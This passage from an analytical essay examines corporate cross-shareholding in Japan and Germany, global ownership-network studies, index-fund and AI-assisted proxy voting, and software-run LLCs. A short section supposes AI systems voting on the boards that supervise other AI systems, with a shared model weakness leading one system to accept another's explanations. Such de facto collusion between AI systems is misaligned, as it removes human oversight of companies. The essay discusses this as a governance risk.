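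In 2024 Japan's three largest banks announced plans to sell about 850 billion yen of such shares, roughly a quarter of what they held. Yamaguchi and Lozano (2024) reported that a rising market made this easier, because the banks could sell at a profit and their business partners were more likely to consent. The banks still sought consent more than twenty years after the law limiting their holdings, which suggests how strong the old understanding was.

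Activist investors, funds that buy a stake in a company and campaign for changes, have also pushed companies to unwind cross-shareholdings. In March 2026 GDN Online reported that Toyota planned to have friendly banks and insurers sell about $19 billion of its shares. The American activist fund Elliott had just forced Toyota to raise its offer for an affiliate, Toyota Industries. Toyota had itself been one of the friendly shareholders that helped Koito's managers defeat Pickens in 1990.

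Nintendo announced in late February that banks would sell $1.9 billion of its shares and that it would buy back some of its stock. One of the sellers, Kyoto Financial, had held Nintendo shares since the 1960s. Nintendo approached the bank about the sale, so Nintendo's managers were asking to give up some of the protection the bank's stake gave them. Kyoto Financial held about 1 trillion yen of cross-shareholdings in September 2023, and its policy is to cut them by more than 100 billion yen by March 2029.

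People in the market disagree about who deserves credit for the change in Japan. Nicholas Smith, a strategist at the broker CLSA, said that former prime minister Shinzo Abe had started it and that activists were only "in the sidecar". Others quoted in the same report emphasized managers' fear of becoming an activist's target. The effects of reform and activism are hard to separate, because an activist's complaint carries more weight when the stock exchange has already made the same one.

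Some shares that Japanese companies appear to have sold may only have been relabelled. Companies have to list their largest strategic shareholdings, which they keep for the sake of a business relationship. In March 2024 the Financial Services Agency, Japan's financial regulator, noted that some companies might be avoiding this by claiming to hold the shares only for trading, according to Global Finance's *Japan Megabanks' Sale Of Strategic Shares Marks Big Priority Shift*. The holder of a relabelled share can still vote for the same managers. Among 500 large companies, average strategic holdings fell from 13.5 percent of net assets in 2015 to 8.4 percent in 2023, and relabelling could account for some of that fall.

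Even so, bidders now have a real chance. Nomura (2026) describes a boom in foreign purchases of Japanese companies, such as the Taiwanese company Yageo's takeover of the sensor maker Shibaura Electronics after a bidding war.

### What the record low of 17.7 percent measures

The Tokyo Stock Exchange's *Summary of 2025 Shareownership Survey* (2026) shows that business corporations held 17.7 percent of Japanese listed shares by value at the end of fiscal 2025 (March 2026), the lowest figure since the survey began. It also shows that banks and insurers reduced their shareholdings faster than business corporations did.

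| Holder | 1990 | 2000 | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City and regional banks | 15.7% | 10.1% | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| Life insurers | 12.0% | 8.2% | 3.4% | 2.7% |
| Other insurers | 3.9% | 2.7% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Business corporations | 30.1% | 21.8% | 22.6% | 17.7% |
| Foreign investors | 4.7% | 18.8% | 29.8% | 34.7% |
| Individuals | 20.4% | 19.4% | 17.5% | 17.4% |

The 17.7 percent is not a measure of cross-shareholding. It includes one-way stakes, such as a parent company's stake in a listed subsidiary. It also includes most treasury shares, because the survey classifies a company's own shares by the type of company that holds them. Treasury shares made up 4.4 percent of the market. But the figure leaves out shares held by friendly banks and insurers.

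A fall in the percentage does not prove that anyone sold. The value of business corporations' holdings rose by 21 percent in fiscal 2025, but the market rose by 28 percent, so their percentage of the total fell.

Direct estimates of cross-shareholding vary widely with the definition. Nomura's *Japan Cross-Shareholdings Enter a Dynamic New Era* (2024) gives a ratio of 30.8 percent for March 2024, more than three times Jidinger and Miyajima's figure for the mid-2000s. Cross-shareholdings are very unlikely to have tripled during two decades of selling, so the two figures must be based on different definitions. The decline in cross-shareholding is much better established than its level.

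### The German ring and the taxes that preserved it

Germany had a single large network, while Japan had several groups. In 1996 the German network connected 60 of the country's 100 largest companies (Höpner and Krempel 2004, *The Politics of the German Company Network*). Large industrial companies seldom held shares in one another. Banks and insurers formed a ring at the centre and held stakes in industry. When two companies did hold shares in each other, one of them was usually Allianz.

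The tie between Allianz and Munich Re dated from 1921. The heads of the two insurers agreed that Munich Re would hold 25 percent of Allianz and that at least three managers of each company could sit on the other's supervisory board. They also divided the market, with Allianz insuring the public and Munich Re insuring other insurers.

German tax law later made such holdings expensive to sell. In the decades after the Second World War, a company paid no tax on dividends from a stake of more than 25 percent, but it paid heavy tax on the profit if it sold the stake. Suppose a bank bought shares for 10 that are now worth 100, and the tax takes 40 percent of the gain. After selling, the bank has 64 left to invest, and it would need a return more than 50 percent higher to match its old income. In 1993 Helmut Kohl's government lowered the threshold for tax-free dividends to 10 percent, and Deutsche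 Bank raised its stake in Allianz to that level.

The banks had begun to lose interest long before. In 1973 Deutsche Bank announced that it would acquire no more industrial stakes above 25 percent and was willing to sell some it already held. In 1979 an official commission proposed banning bank stakes above that size, and Alfred Herrhausen of Deutsche Bank said this would not be excessive. Höpner and Krempel suspect that the bank hoped for tax relief on any sales the law forced it to make. The plan lapsed when the government changed in 1982. Höpner and Krempel conclude that tax policy preserved the network for longer than its central companies wanted. Herrhausen's remark is weak evidence for this, but the 1973 announcement also supports it, and the purchase of Allianz shares in 1993 shows how closely the bank followed its tax incentives.

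Competition then divided the firms in the ring. When Deutsche Bank announced in 1988 that it would start a life insurer, Allianz's chief executive left the bank's advisory circle. The large banks also wanted to become international investment banks, which earn fees by advising on takeovers. A bank with a reputation for shielding its German partners would have trouble winning work from those partners' competitors.

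Deutsche Bank's behaviour in two takeover fights shows the change. In 1992 and 1993 it bought more shares in the tyre maker Continental to help its managers resist Italy's Pirelli. In 1997 it backed and advised on a hostile bid by the steelmaker Krupp for its rival Thyssen, although a Deutsche Bank representative sat on Thyssen's supervisory board. Thyssen's managers could no longer count on the bank's support.

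Gerhard Schröder's government abolished the tax on profits from selling large stakes, with effect from 2002. A few years earlier, his party had wanted to ban banks from owning more than 5 percent of an industrial company. By 2000 he and his finance minister thought the network was breaking up anyway and saw no need to fight the banks over it.

### How much of the German network is left

Between 1996 and 2000, the number of connected companies fell from 60 to 41, and the number of shareholdings among the 100 largest companies fell from 168 to 80. The tax exemption can't have caused this by making sales cheaper, because it didn't take effect until 2002, and owners who expected it had good reason to wait. Mergers explain part of the fall, since a shareholding between two companies disappears when they combine. The counts also exaggerate the change. When Höpner and Krempel weighted each stake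 by the value the company produced, they found that the holdings shrank by only 14 percent.

The exemption seems to have mattered more later. *The Demise of Germany, Inc* compares the 150 largest listed companies in 1998 and 2006 and attributes the break-up especially to the 2000 tax law. In 2006 the Monopolies Commission, which advises the German government on competition, saw signs that the whole network was dissolving (idw, 2006).

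The commission counted 40 shareholdings of more than 1 percent among the 100 largest companies in 2022, two fewer than in 2020. Only 11 of the companies held such stakes, down from a peak of 39 in 1996, according to its report to the Bundestag. Allianz held three, down from 12 in 2020. Together, the stakes represented 2.4 percent of what the 100 companies produced. The commission changed its data source in 2012, so comparisons with the 1990s are approximate.

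The remaining holdings have little in common with the old ring. The two largest are the 30 percent stakes that Mercedes-Benz kept in Daimler Truck and Siemens kept in Siemens Energy after spinning them off. Deutsche Bank has 20 of the 40 holdings. However, many of these may be investments that its subsidiary DWS, a fund manager, holds for customers, because the commission credits a parent with its subsidiaries' shares.

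### Whether any network ended without outside pressure

Japanese banks had the least choice, because capital rules made holding shares risky and the 2001 law forced them to sell. Companies that sold bank shares had more freedom and acted largely to protect their own money, but accounting rules and credit ratings exposed losses that their managers might otherwise have ignored.

Shareholdings by ordinary companies are a useful comparison because the 2001 law did not cover them. These companies' share of the stock market hardly changed between 2000 and 2015, while the banks' share fell by nearly two thirds. The companies' share fell clearly only after the governance code was introduced, when the stock exchange and activists had also begun to press for sales. The figures are too crude to prove that this pressure caused the fall, but they provide no evidence that managers would have sold on their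 own.

Germany came closest to a voluntary break-up. No law forced the banks to sell their shares, and until 2002 the tax system penalised sales. The banks sold mainly because they saw better business elsewhere, a judgement they reached under pressure from competing banks and from investors who wanted higher returns. By contrast, Sweden's ownership loop around Industrivärden broke up after a press scandal, and Korean groups removed most of their loops under a ban on new ones.

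The members' own interests mostly determined who left these networks first. Companies that could borrow from bond investors sold their shareholdings before those that needed a bank, and German banks left when their shareholdings got in the way of more profitable work.

Most of the outside pressure worked because firms needed something from outsiders, such as capital, a good credit rating or a higher share price. A group that paid for everything out of its own profits would face much less of that pressure. A legal limit like the one on Japanese banks would still bind such a group if the law covered its members and somebody enforced it.

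## Is there already a closed core in global company ownership?

The Japanese and German networks each covered one country, but *The network of global corporate control* (Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston, 2011) described one that crosses borders. It found a central core of mostly financial companies that together owned about three quarters of the core's shares. By the paper's measure, 147 members of this core had nearly 40 percent of the control over the world's transnational corporations. If core companies held a majority of the votes in every member, the core would already be a closed loop.

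### How the researchers mapped ownership

Vitali and colleagues used Orbis, a commercial database that in 2007 listed about 37 million people and companies and 13 million shareholdings. They picked out companies that held at least 10 percent of other companies in more than one country and kept one company for each multinational group. This gave them 43,060 transnational corporations.

A computer then traced everything each corporation owned, directly or through other companies, and all its recorded shareholders. The resulting network had 600,508 members and about a million shareholdings. Roughly three quarters of the members belonged to a single connected piece, and the corporations in that piece earned 94 percent of all the corporations' revenue.

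Within this piece the researchers looked for strongly connected components, which are groups where every company can be reached from every other by following shareholdings from owner to owned. Two companies with a cross-shareholding form one, and so does a circular shareholding. Nearly all the components had between two and 21 members, and the second largest had 286, all Taiwanese. The largest, which they called the core, had companies from 26 countries, 1,347 of them according to the paper's text and 1,318 according to its tables. In *Backbone of complex networks of corporations* (2009), Glattfelder and Battiston had already reported similar structures inside many national stock markets.

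### An example with five companies

Suppose Alder owns 10 percent of Birch, Birch owns 10 percent of Cedar, and Cedar owns 10 percent of Alder. Dogwood owns 60 percent of Alder, and Cedar owns 60 percent of Elm. The remaining shares belong to small investors who do not appear in the database.

Alder, Birch and Cedar form a strongly connected component. Dogwood is outside it because none of the others owns any of Dogwood, and Elm is outside it because Elm owns nothing. The three companies hold only 10 percent of one another, and Dogwood elects Alder's board. The stakes in a strongly connected component can be any size, so it can be very far from a closed loop.

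To measure control, Vitali and colleagues needed a rule for turning shares into power, and they tried three:

- Under the proportional rule, a 10 percent stake gives 10 percent of the control.
- Under the majority rule, a shareholder with more than half the shares has full control and the others have none.
- The relative rule squares each recorded stake and divides it by the sum of the squares. Dogwood's 60 percent of Alder then gives it 97 percent of the control, against 3 percent for Cedar. Alder has full control of Birch with only 10 percent, because nobody else's stake is on record.

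They then passed control up the chains with an equation much like the ownership equation. An owner's control is the revenue of the companies it controls plus whatever those companies control in turn, both weighted by the rule. To stop revenue from going round a loop repeatedly, they removed the shareholdings that lead back to the company they were measuring. If each of the five companies has revenue of 100, the results are as follows:

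| Company | Proportional rule | Majority rule | Relative rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogwood | 67 | 100 | 389 |
| Alder | 12 | 0 | 300 |
| Birch | 17 | 0 | 203 |
| Cedar | 71 | 100 | 105 |
| Elm | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Alder controls no companies under the majority rule and three under the relative rule. The last column adds up to 997, although the five companies have a total revenue of only 500, because the calculation counts the same revenue for every owner along a chain.

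### The 147 companies

In the real network, 737 owners held 80 percent of the control. Among them were 147 transnational corporations in the core, which together held 38 percent. Vitali and colleagues called these 147 corporations a "super-entity" and wrote that the group had almost full control over itself.

Barclays came first in the ranking, with 4 percent of all control. The French insurer AXA, State Street and JPMorgan Chase were also near the top. Lehman Brothers, which went bankrupt in 2008, was 34th. The fund managers Capital Group and FMR (the company behind Fidelity) ranked second and third but were outside the core, because the database showed no core company owning shares in either.

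### Shares held for clients

About three quarters of the core companies were financial firms, and many such firms hold shares for savers and pension funds. Barclays probably ranked first because of its fund-management business. It sold that business to BlackRock in 2009, and BlackRock ranked first in later rankings.

Vitali and colleagues replied that a fund manager can influence a company even if it bought the shares only as an investment. It can vote the shares or privately offer its support in return for something it wants, such as the job of running the company's pension plan. This is a good answer about control, because whoever votes the shares helps elect the board, even if someone else receives the dividends.

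However, some of the cited evidence makes the core seem less likely to protect managers. In research on American mutual funds, a Fidelity fund voted against management on 33 percent of governance proposals, and 11 others averaged more than 60 percent. By contrast, Japan's stable shareholders almost never opposed management.

### Small stakes counted as control

A more technical objection is that the researchers assumed control where there may be none. Someone with 5 percent of a company may never decide a vote, but the proportional rule still gives that shareholder 5 percent of the control. Their reply was that all three rules produced nearly the same result:

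| Rule | Owners with 80% of the control | Core corporations among them | Those corporations' share of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 763 | 151 | 39.5% |
| Majority | 737 | 147 | 38.4% |
| Relative | 648 | 122 | 37.3% |

This agreement is surprising, because a strict majority rule should give almost no control to a fund manager with small stakes in thousands of companies. Mizuno, Doi and Kurizaki (2020), in *The power of corporate control in the global ownership network*, applied the majority rule to 2016 data and got a very different ranking. The Chinese government came first, and oil companies and carmakers were prominent. State Street was 485th, BlackRock 882nd and Vanguard 96,635th.

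The two studies used different years and samples, which could explain part of the gap. But the 2011 appendix also contains a worked example, labelled as using the majority rule, in which control equals ownership, which is the proportional rule. It is therefore doubtful that the published figures tested a strict majority rule, so the agreement between the rules is weaker support than it appears.

Mizuno and colleagues also objected that the 2011 measure does not combine stakes properly. Suppose a shareholder owns 30 percent of a company directly and controls a second company that owns another 25 percent of the first. Together these stakes make a majority, but the majority rule is applied to each one separately, so the shareholder is not counted as having control.

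### Tracing control to ultimate owners

Their own measure treats each company as a voting contest. A computer puts the shareholders in random order and adds up their votes until it reaches a majority. The shareholder who completes the majority wins control of the company, along with the votes that company holds in other companies. The computer repeats this thousands of times, and an owner's power over a company is the proportion of rounds in which it wins control.

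If three shareholders have 40, 30 and 30 percent, each has a one-in-three chance of control, since any two of them make a majority. Suppose the second shareholder also owns half of the third. Half the time it controls the third shareholder and so has 60 percent of the votes. Otherwise it has its usual one-in-three chance. Its overall chance of control is therefore two thirds, although the first shareholder has the largest direct stake.

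Mizuno and colleagues applied this to 49 million companies and 69 million shareholders. By direct stakes alone, BlackRock was the world's most powerful shareholder. When they traced control back to ultimate owners, it fell to 31,340th, because it had large shareholders of its own, including the American bank PNC, which held 21 percent. In that ranking, the Chinese government came first and Norway's second, and seven of the top 20 were governments.

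This is good evidence that the importance of financial firms depends on whether the measure counts the firm that casts the votes or the owner who might instruct it. It is less convincing as a list of who really has power. HSBC Custody Nominees, an Australian custodian, came 12th, although it holds shares in its own name for other people. The method is also designed to find an owner at the top of every chain, so it could not easily detect a closed loop with no such owner.

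Mizuno, Doi and Kurizaki (2023), in *The flow of corporate control in the global ownership network*, extended the measure to firms in the middle of an ownership chain, such as fund managers. On the extended measure, some governments still had more influence than the big fund managers. They assume that a controlled company always votes as its controlling owner wishes, which is doubtful for a fund manager with many small shareholders.

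### Whether the core acts together

Vitali and colleagues acknowledged that no study had shown whether the core had ever acted as a bloc. They thought it possible because smaller cross-shareholdings had affected competition in industries such as airlines and steel.

A core can also form without anyone planning it. *Spontaneous Centralization of Control in a Network of Company Ownerships* lists several ordinary reasons for companies to buy one another's shares, including dividends, speculation and the exchange of knowledge, so collusion between managers is only one possible explanation.

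Glattfelder and Battiston (2019), in *The Architecture of Power*, also left open whether the leading shareholders act together. They argued that real power may be invisible, so a lack of visible influence does not prove that nobody is exercising power. That is true, but it is not evidence of cooperation, because it would also be true of a core whose members never cooperated. The case for coordination in Japan rested on shareholders' actions, and there is no comparable record for the global core.

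### How the core changed after 2007

Glattfelder and Battiston repeated the exercise for each year from 2007 to 2012 and included all the companies in Orbis with usable data, not only those connected to transnational corporations. By 2012 the network had nearly 36 million members. The core shrank from 3,005 companies in 2007 to 2,320 in 2009, during the financial crisis, and had grown to 2,554 by 2012.

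The core's membership was much less stable than its size. Fifty-one percent of the companies in the core in 2008 had left by 2009. Nearly all of these were still in the database but had lost the shareholdings that connected them to the core in both directions. Many were probably minor members, because turnover was lower among the most influential companies. Glattfelder and Battiston redefined the super-entity as the top 5 percent of the core by influence, which gave between 101 and 150 companies a year. Seventy companies, including State Street, JPMorgan and Shell, were in this group every year.

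They also replaced the old measure of control with one of potential influence, based on the proportional rule. For a group, they counted each company's revenue only once. By this measure, the super-entity could influence 19.7 percent of all revenue in the network in 2007 and 16 percent in 2012. The 2007 figure is about half the 2011 study's 38 percent for the same year. The wider sample explains some of the difference, but the older figure also added up the control of owners who were often in the same chains.

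Within the group, influence moved from European banks to American fund managers, and that shift has continued. *Corporate financialization in the age of asset managers* (Bua, Dosi and colleagues, 2026) covers the shareholdings of managers that run about 90 percent of the industry's assets. These managers now hold 40 percent of the shares in the world's largest listed companies, a proportion that has risen by 22 percent since 2013. Most earlier work was narrower. For example, a 2025 study by Prodani and colleagues covered only the three largest managers and a group of companies linked to environmental damage.

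The 40 percent is a large block of votes, but on average it is short of a majority even if every manager votes the same way. It also measures what managers own in other companies, whereas a loop would require those companies, or others they control, to own the managers in return.

### Whether the core is a closed loop

The core is not a fully closed loop. Vitali and colleagues state that no group of companies has complete control of itself.

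It is harder to tell whether the core's members hold enough votes in each other to form a closed loop. Vitali and colleagues wrote that core companies "cumulatively hold the majority share of each other", but their evidence is that members own three quarters of the core as a whole. That can be true even if outsiders own most of some core companies.

Suppose a bank wholly owns three subsidiaries, and each subsidiary owns 1 percent of the bank. The four companies form a strongly connected component. Together, its members hold 100 percent of each subsidiary and 3 percent of the bank, so on average 76 percent of each company is owned within the component. Yet outsiders own 97 percent of the bank and, through it, control all four companies.

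This may be close to the real situation. Of the 1,318 companies in the 2011 tables, 295 were among the transnational corporations, and the other 1,023 were companies in which those corporations held shares, directly or indirectly. The tables do not show how many of these 1,023 were subsidiaries.

A better test would remove every company in which the other members hold half the votes or less, then repeat with those that remain until no more drop out. Any companies left would form a closed loop. In the example, the bank would be removed first, then its subsidiaries. Neither the 2011 study nor its 2019 successor reports such a test, so they show that large ownership loops exist, but not that any group in the core holds a majority of the votes in all its members.

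Such a majority would probably need the combined stakes of many companies. In 2016 the three largest shareholders of JPMorgan, a leading member of the core, were BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, and together they held less than 16 percent of it.

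## Index funds and automated voting

BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street hold their JPMorgan shares mostly for savers. Many of these savers invest in index funds, which buy every company on a list such as the S&P 500 (about 500 large American companies). The saver owns part of the fund, the fund owns the shares, and the company that manages the fund usually decides how to vote them. Savers can therefore lose the votes attached to their investments even when no company buys shares in another. Fund managers have begun to hand some of the voting work to software.

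### Who votes a saver's shares

According to the data site base.report, the three managers together held about 22 percent of McDonald's tradable shares in March 2025. The site's figures for the exchange operator CME Group add up to about 23 percent.

These percentages understate the three managers' voting power, because many other shareholders don't vote. Holders of about a quarter of Goldman Sachs's shares did not vote in 2025 on $80 million in bonuses for its two top executives, according to Hunter (2026), in *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode*. With the same turnout at McDonald's, 22 percent of the shares would be 29 percent of the votes cast. The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimated in 2019 that the three managers cast about a quarter of the votes at S&P 500 companies, and that this share could reach 40 percent within two decades.

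John Coates, another legal scholar, warned in 2018 that index investing would give about twelve people practical power over most large American companies. Bebchuk and Hirst worried more that fund managers would not use their power. Suppose a manager's funds hold 5 percent of a company and charge savers 0.1 percent a year. If the manager runs a campaign that makes the company worth $100 million more, the savers gain $5 million and the manager gains $5,000 a year in fees. The manager may also lose the job of running the company's pension plan because of the campaign. Bua and colleagues point out that a company's own executives usually have more at stake in it than the fund managers who vote on them.

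The voting record is consistent with this. *US Proxy-Voting Trends* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that support for management's resolutions averaged 95.6 percent in 2025, and that the ten largest American fund managers were more supportive than the other 40 in the sample. These figures don't prove deference, because most resolutions are routine and companies may drop those that big shareholders oppose in private. The three managers also publish voting guidelines, and *A Guide to the Big Three's Proxy Voting Policies & Guidance* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) identifies the failures that may lead them to withhold support from directors.

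### Funds that own shares in fund managers

BlackRock, State Street and T. Rowe Price are all in the S&P 500, so a fund that tracks the index has to buy shares in all three, even if one of them manages the fund. According to March 2025 figures from base.report, Vanguard held 12.3 percent of T. Rowe Price's tradable shares, BlackRock 9.8 percent and State Street 6.7 percent, nearly 29 percent in total. State Street's main S&P 500 fund held 1.2 percent of BlackRock in February 2026, and one Vanguard fund held 0.9 percent, according to base.report.

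Levy and Szafarz name the American mutual fund industry as a significant case of cross-ownership, but they calculated managers' voting power only for Allianz and give no comparable figure for BlackRock. Bua and colleagues' large dataset doesn't provide one either, because they excluded fund managers from the companies whose shareholders they studied.

Unlike Allianz's stake in Munich Re, which was the insurer's own asset, a fund's BlackRock shares belong to savers, who receive the dividends. The shares don't appear on the fund manager's balance sheet, so only the voting is circular.

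Delaware's exception for shares held in a fiduciary capacity may let a fund manager vote shares in its own company that it holds for clients. Section 20 of the Investment Company Act would matter only if the manager also owned more than 3 percent of the fund. The main safeguard is the manager's duty to its clients. Under the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* (December 2026), a manager with voting authority must vote in the client's best interest, disclose conflicts and obtain informed consent to them.

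To address the conflict, BlackRock has an independent fiduciary decide how its funds vote their BlackRock shares. This keeps BlackRock's managers from electing themselves, but State Street and BlackRock can still vote on each other's directors, and each has the same reason to be lenient as Alder's and Birch's managers. Their stakes in each other are too small, though, for either to protect the other from a determined majority.

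Vanguard has no listed shares. Its American funds own the company that manages them, and savers own the funds. The ownership between the funds and the manager is circular, but the savers are outside the circle and elect the funds' boards. They have the legal power to change who is in charge but, like most small shareholders, no reason to organise.

### From proxy advisers to Proxy IQ

Automatic voting grew out of an attempt to protect investors. In 1988 the US Department of Labor declared that voting a pension plan's shares was part of a manager's duty to the plan's members, and the SEC adopted a similar rule for investment advisers in 2003. *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (Daly, 2026) recounts that most advisers came to believe they had to vote on everything. Few could study thousands of companies, so they turned to proxy advisers, firms that recommend how to vote and can submit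 the ballots. The two largest are Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis. Daly, who heads the SEC division that oversees fund managers, complained that these firms could influence companies without buying any shares.

Peter Iliev and Michelle Lowry found in 2015 that more than a quarter of American mutual funds almost always voted as ISS recommended. This agreement alone doesn't show that ISS influenced the funds, since they might have reached the same judgments independently. To test for influence, Nadya Malenko and Yao Shen in 2016 compared companies just above and just below a cutoff that ISS used to decide whose executive pay to examine more closely. The companies were otherwise similar, but those below the cutoff received more negative recommendations. A negative recommendation reduced shareholders' support by about 25 percentage points.

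This is strong evidence that the advice changed votes and that automatic voting can hurt managers, which helps explain why so many executives disliked it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to review the proxy advisers. The Justice Department has also withdrawn a 1987 letter saying it would not take action against ISS, citing competition concerns, according to Law360's *DOJ Pulls ISS Letter, Signals Possible Antitrust Enforcement*. Glass Lewis had announced in October 2025 that in 2027 it would stop offering a single standard set of recommendations and instead tailor its advice to each client.

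In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset-management arm dropped both firms for its American votes and replaced them with an in-house AI system called Proxy IQ. In a memo quoted by Banking Dive, the company said it was the first major investment firm to stop relying entirely on outside proxy advisers for these votes, and a spokesperson expected the change to be complete by the end of March. Fortune (2026) reported that JPMorgan, which manages more than $7 trillion for clients, would rely solely on the new platform.

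*New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026) reports that Proxy IQ analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and gives recommendations to portfolio managers. People can still reject these recommendations, so the system does not decide votes alone. But if each meeting has ten items, it produces more than 30,000 recommendations a year, and portfolio managers may well approve most of them unread, which Galbraith would have called ratification.

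Daly welcomed such tools the same week, with conditions. He said that AI able to carry out its own recommendations should not replace human judgment, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026). He also wanted human oversight and auditable records, according to Asaro, Altman and colleagues in *SEC Investment Management Director Questions ‘Vote-All’ Proxy Practices*. He made these remarks in a speech, and they are not binding.

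### Standing instructions to vote with the board

Companies have found a simpler way to automate votes in their own favour. On September 15, 2025, SEC staff cleared a programme that lets ExxonMobil's individual shareholders give a standing instruction to vote as the board recommends (Breheny, Fox and colleagues, 2025, *SEC Grants No-Action Relief for Retail Voting Program*). Participants may exclude mergers and contested board elections, override the instruction at any meeting, or leave at any time. By March 2026, more than 100,000 shareholders, who together held over 3 percent of Exxon's shares, had enrolled.

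The potential is much larger. Individuals hold about 40 percent of Exxon, and historically 75 percent of them have not voted, according to Manifest's *ExxonMobil’s Retail Voting Programme, Texas Redomicile and the Architecture of Shareholder Disempowerment*. If those nonvoters hold 75 percent of individuals' shares, individuals vote about 10 of every 100 Exxon shares and leave about 30 unvoted. Institutions hold the other 60 and, at their usual turnout of 77 percent, vote about 46.

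Suppose these 56 votes split evenly on a proposal that the board opposes. If those votes stay the same and another 3 shares join the board's side through the programme, the board wins with 31 of 59 votes, or 53 percent. If all 30 unused shares join instead, it wins with 58 of 86, or 67 percent.

Debevoise's *From Persuasion to Enrollment* (2025) describes the result as a "management-aligned voting bloc". Exxon's lawyers at Davis Polk present Exxon's retail voting programme as one more choice for investors, alongside programmes that let fund investors express their own preferences. New York City's comptroller proposed that Exxon offer other instructions too, including one to vote against management. The proposal's supporting statement, posted by PRI, accused Exxon of inconsistency because in 2019 the company had criticised the automatic voting of shares under predetermined policies. The proposal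 failed in May 2026 with 23.5 percent of the votes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Exxon Shareholders Strike Down Changes to Retail Voting Program* (2026).

The SEC staff extended the idea in September 2026, when they told Tesla that any company could run a programme like the one it had proposed. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla (TSLA) wins SEC OK to auto-vote retail shares with board* that Tesla's version casts participants' votes as soon as the company files its final proxy statement, before shareholders have received it. A challenger then has to persuade participants to reverse votes already cast in their name. On October 8 the staff added that companies need offer only one instruction, to follow the board. Hunter reports that companies made little use of such programmes in 2026, so their effect will not be properly tested until 2027.

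These programmes give managers something like Japan's stable shareholders without companies having to buy each other's shares. The protection is weaker, however, because an Exxon shareholder can sell to a bidder at any time, and the voting instruction doesn't pass to the buyer. The programmes therefore help a board much more against a campaign for votes than against a takeover bid.

### What happens if index funds stop voting

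The legal scholar Dorothy Lund argued in 2018 that index funds have so little reason to inform themselves that lawmakers should consider restricting their votes. The SEC's guidance of December 2026 lets managers and clients agree to similar limits, under which the manager of an index fund does not vote, only abstains, or votes only on certain matters such as mergers.

*SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (Almazora, 2026) describes two other arrangements that the guidance covers. In mirror voting, the manager casts the fund's votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders' votes. In pass-through voting, the fund's investors state their preferences or choose a voting policy, and the fund divides its votes accordingly.

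Ownership loops become more powerful when index funds abstain. Birch owns 40 of Alder's 100 shares. If index funds own 22 of the other 60 and stop voting, the remaining investors have 38 votes. Birch's managers would win every election of Alder's board, even if all the other voters opposed them. Mirror voting would produce the same winner, because the funds would copy a result that Birch had decided. Lund's proposal may make sense at a company with scattered owners, but it would be dangerous at one where a large block of shares votes with the managers.

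Shareholders may also have less to vote on. In September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish the federal rule that requires companies to put qualifying shareholder proposals on their ballots. Under *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), state law and each company's own rules would determine whether a proposal goes on the ballot.

### AI systems that vote on AI-run firms

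Suppose AI systems run Alder and index funds own all of it, with no cross-shareholdings. Human savers are entitled to everything Alder owns. The funds' managers leave the voting to AI systems because no single company matters much to their fees. AI systems would then decide whether to keep the directors who are supposed to supervise other AI systems. If the fund managers are also AI-run, the whole process could happen without a person making any decision.

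A shared weakness could produce the same result as the two sets of systems coordinating. If both used the same developer's model, whatever led Alder's system to produce its explanations might also lead the voting system to accept them.

People still write the voting policies, and this can be a powerful check. If the three big managers adopted a rule to oppose any board that could not overrule its company's AI systems, roughly a fifth of the shares at many large companies would follow it at the next meeting. Few campaigns by small shareholders could achieve as much, so the concentration that worried Coates would help in this case. EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026) reports that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said on December 3, 2026 that advisers remain responsible for their votes when they use proxy firms, and there is no obvious reason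 to treat software differently. But a written policy controls votes only if someone can tell whether a company complies with it. A fund manager that relied on AI systems to judge whether Alder's board was in charge would have the original problem again.

Savers can also take back their votes, which outside shareholders in a closed loop cannot do. More than 900 American funds offered this option, called pass-through voting, in the year to June 2026, up from about 400 a year earlier. Vanguard's programme grew from 82,000 investors to 507,000, with $151 billion in assets. That is only about 1 percent of Vanguard's more than 50 million investors, and many participants don't use their choice to supervise managers. Weighted by assets, 38 percent chose to vote with the company's board and 28 percent chose the fund's own policy. The right to take back votes matters mostly in a scandal big enough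 to make savers pay attention.

Automation might make voting more independent. Software can read every proxy statement at little cost, which weakens one of Bebchuk and Hirst's reasons for expecting fund managers to be passive. Software also has no career that depends on the goodwill of the people it votes on, unlike the Swedish executives who sat on one another's boards. Management usually won easily when people cast the votes, so even moderately strict software would be stricter than they were. But the fund manager still chooses and instructs the software, and a manager that wants a company's pension business can instruct it to be lenient.

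Independence also depends on how many different systems do the voting. JPMorgan now uses its own system in place of advice that many investors shared, which should make votes less uniform. If most fund managers bought the same system, they would recreate the uniformity that Daly criticised in proxy advice. He suggested that investors who habitually follow one adviser in votes over control might count as a group under the disclosure rules. Asaro and colleagues doubt this, because investors who don't know of one another can hardly act in concert. Their doubt seems right for investors who happen to buy the same advice, but it is less convincing when a single AI model votes for many funds, since one system would then make all the decisions.

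## Can companies controlled by software own one another under present law?

Software that votes a fund's shares still acts for the savers who own the fund, but the legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that American law already lets software run a company with no human owner. In one version of his argument, two companies own each other.

### The operating agreement

The argument concerns the limited liability company, or LLC, a flexible type of American company that is mostly not publicly traded. Its owners, called members, can be people or other companies. An LLC needs no board of directors and usually no annual meeting. A private contract, the operating agreement, determines who makes its decisions and how.

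LLC operating agreements already give legal effect to calculations. If an agreement sets the owners' payments by a formula that a program works out, a court will enforce the payments even if nobody understands the details. Bayern argues in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that an agreement could also commit the company to do whatever a program decides, provided a court can verify the decision. If the program chose to buy a house, the LLC would sign the contract and own the house.

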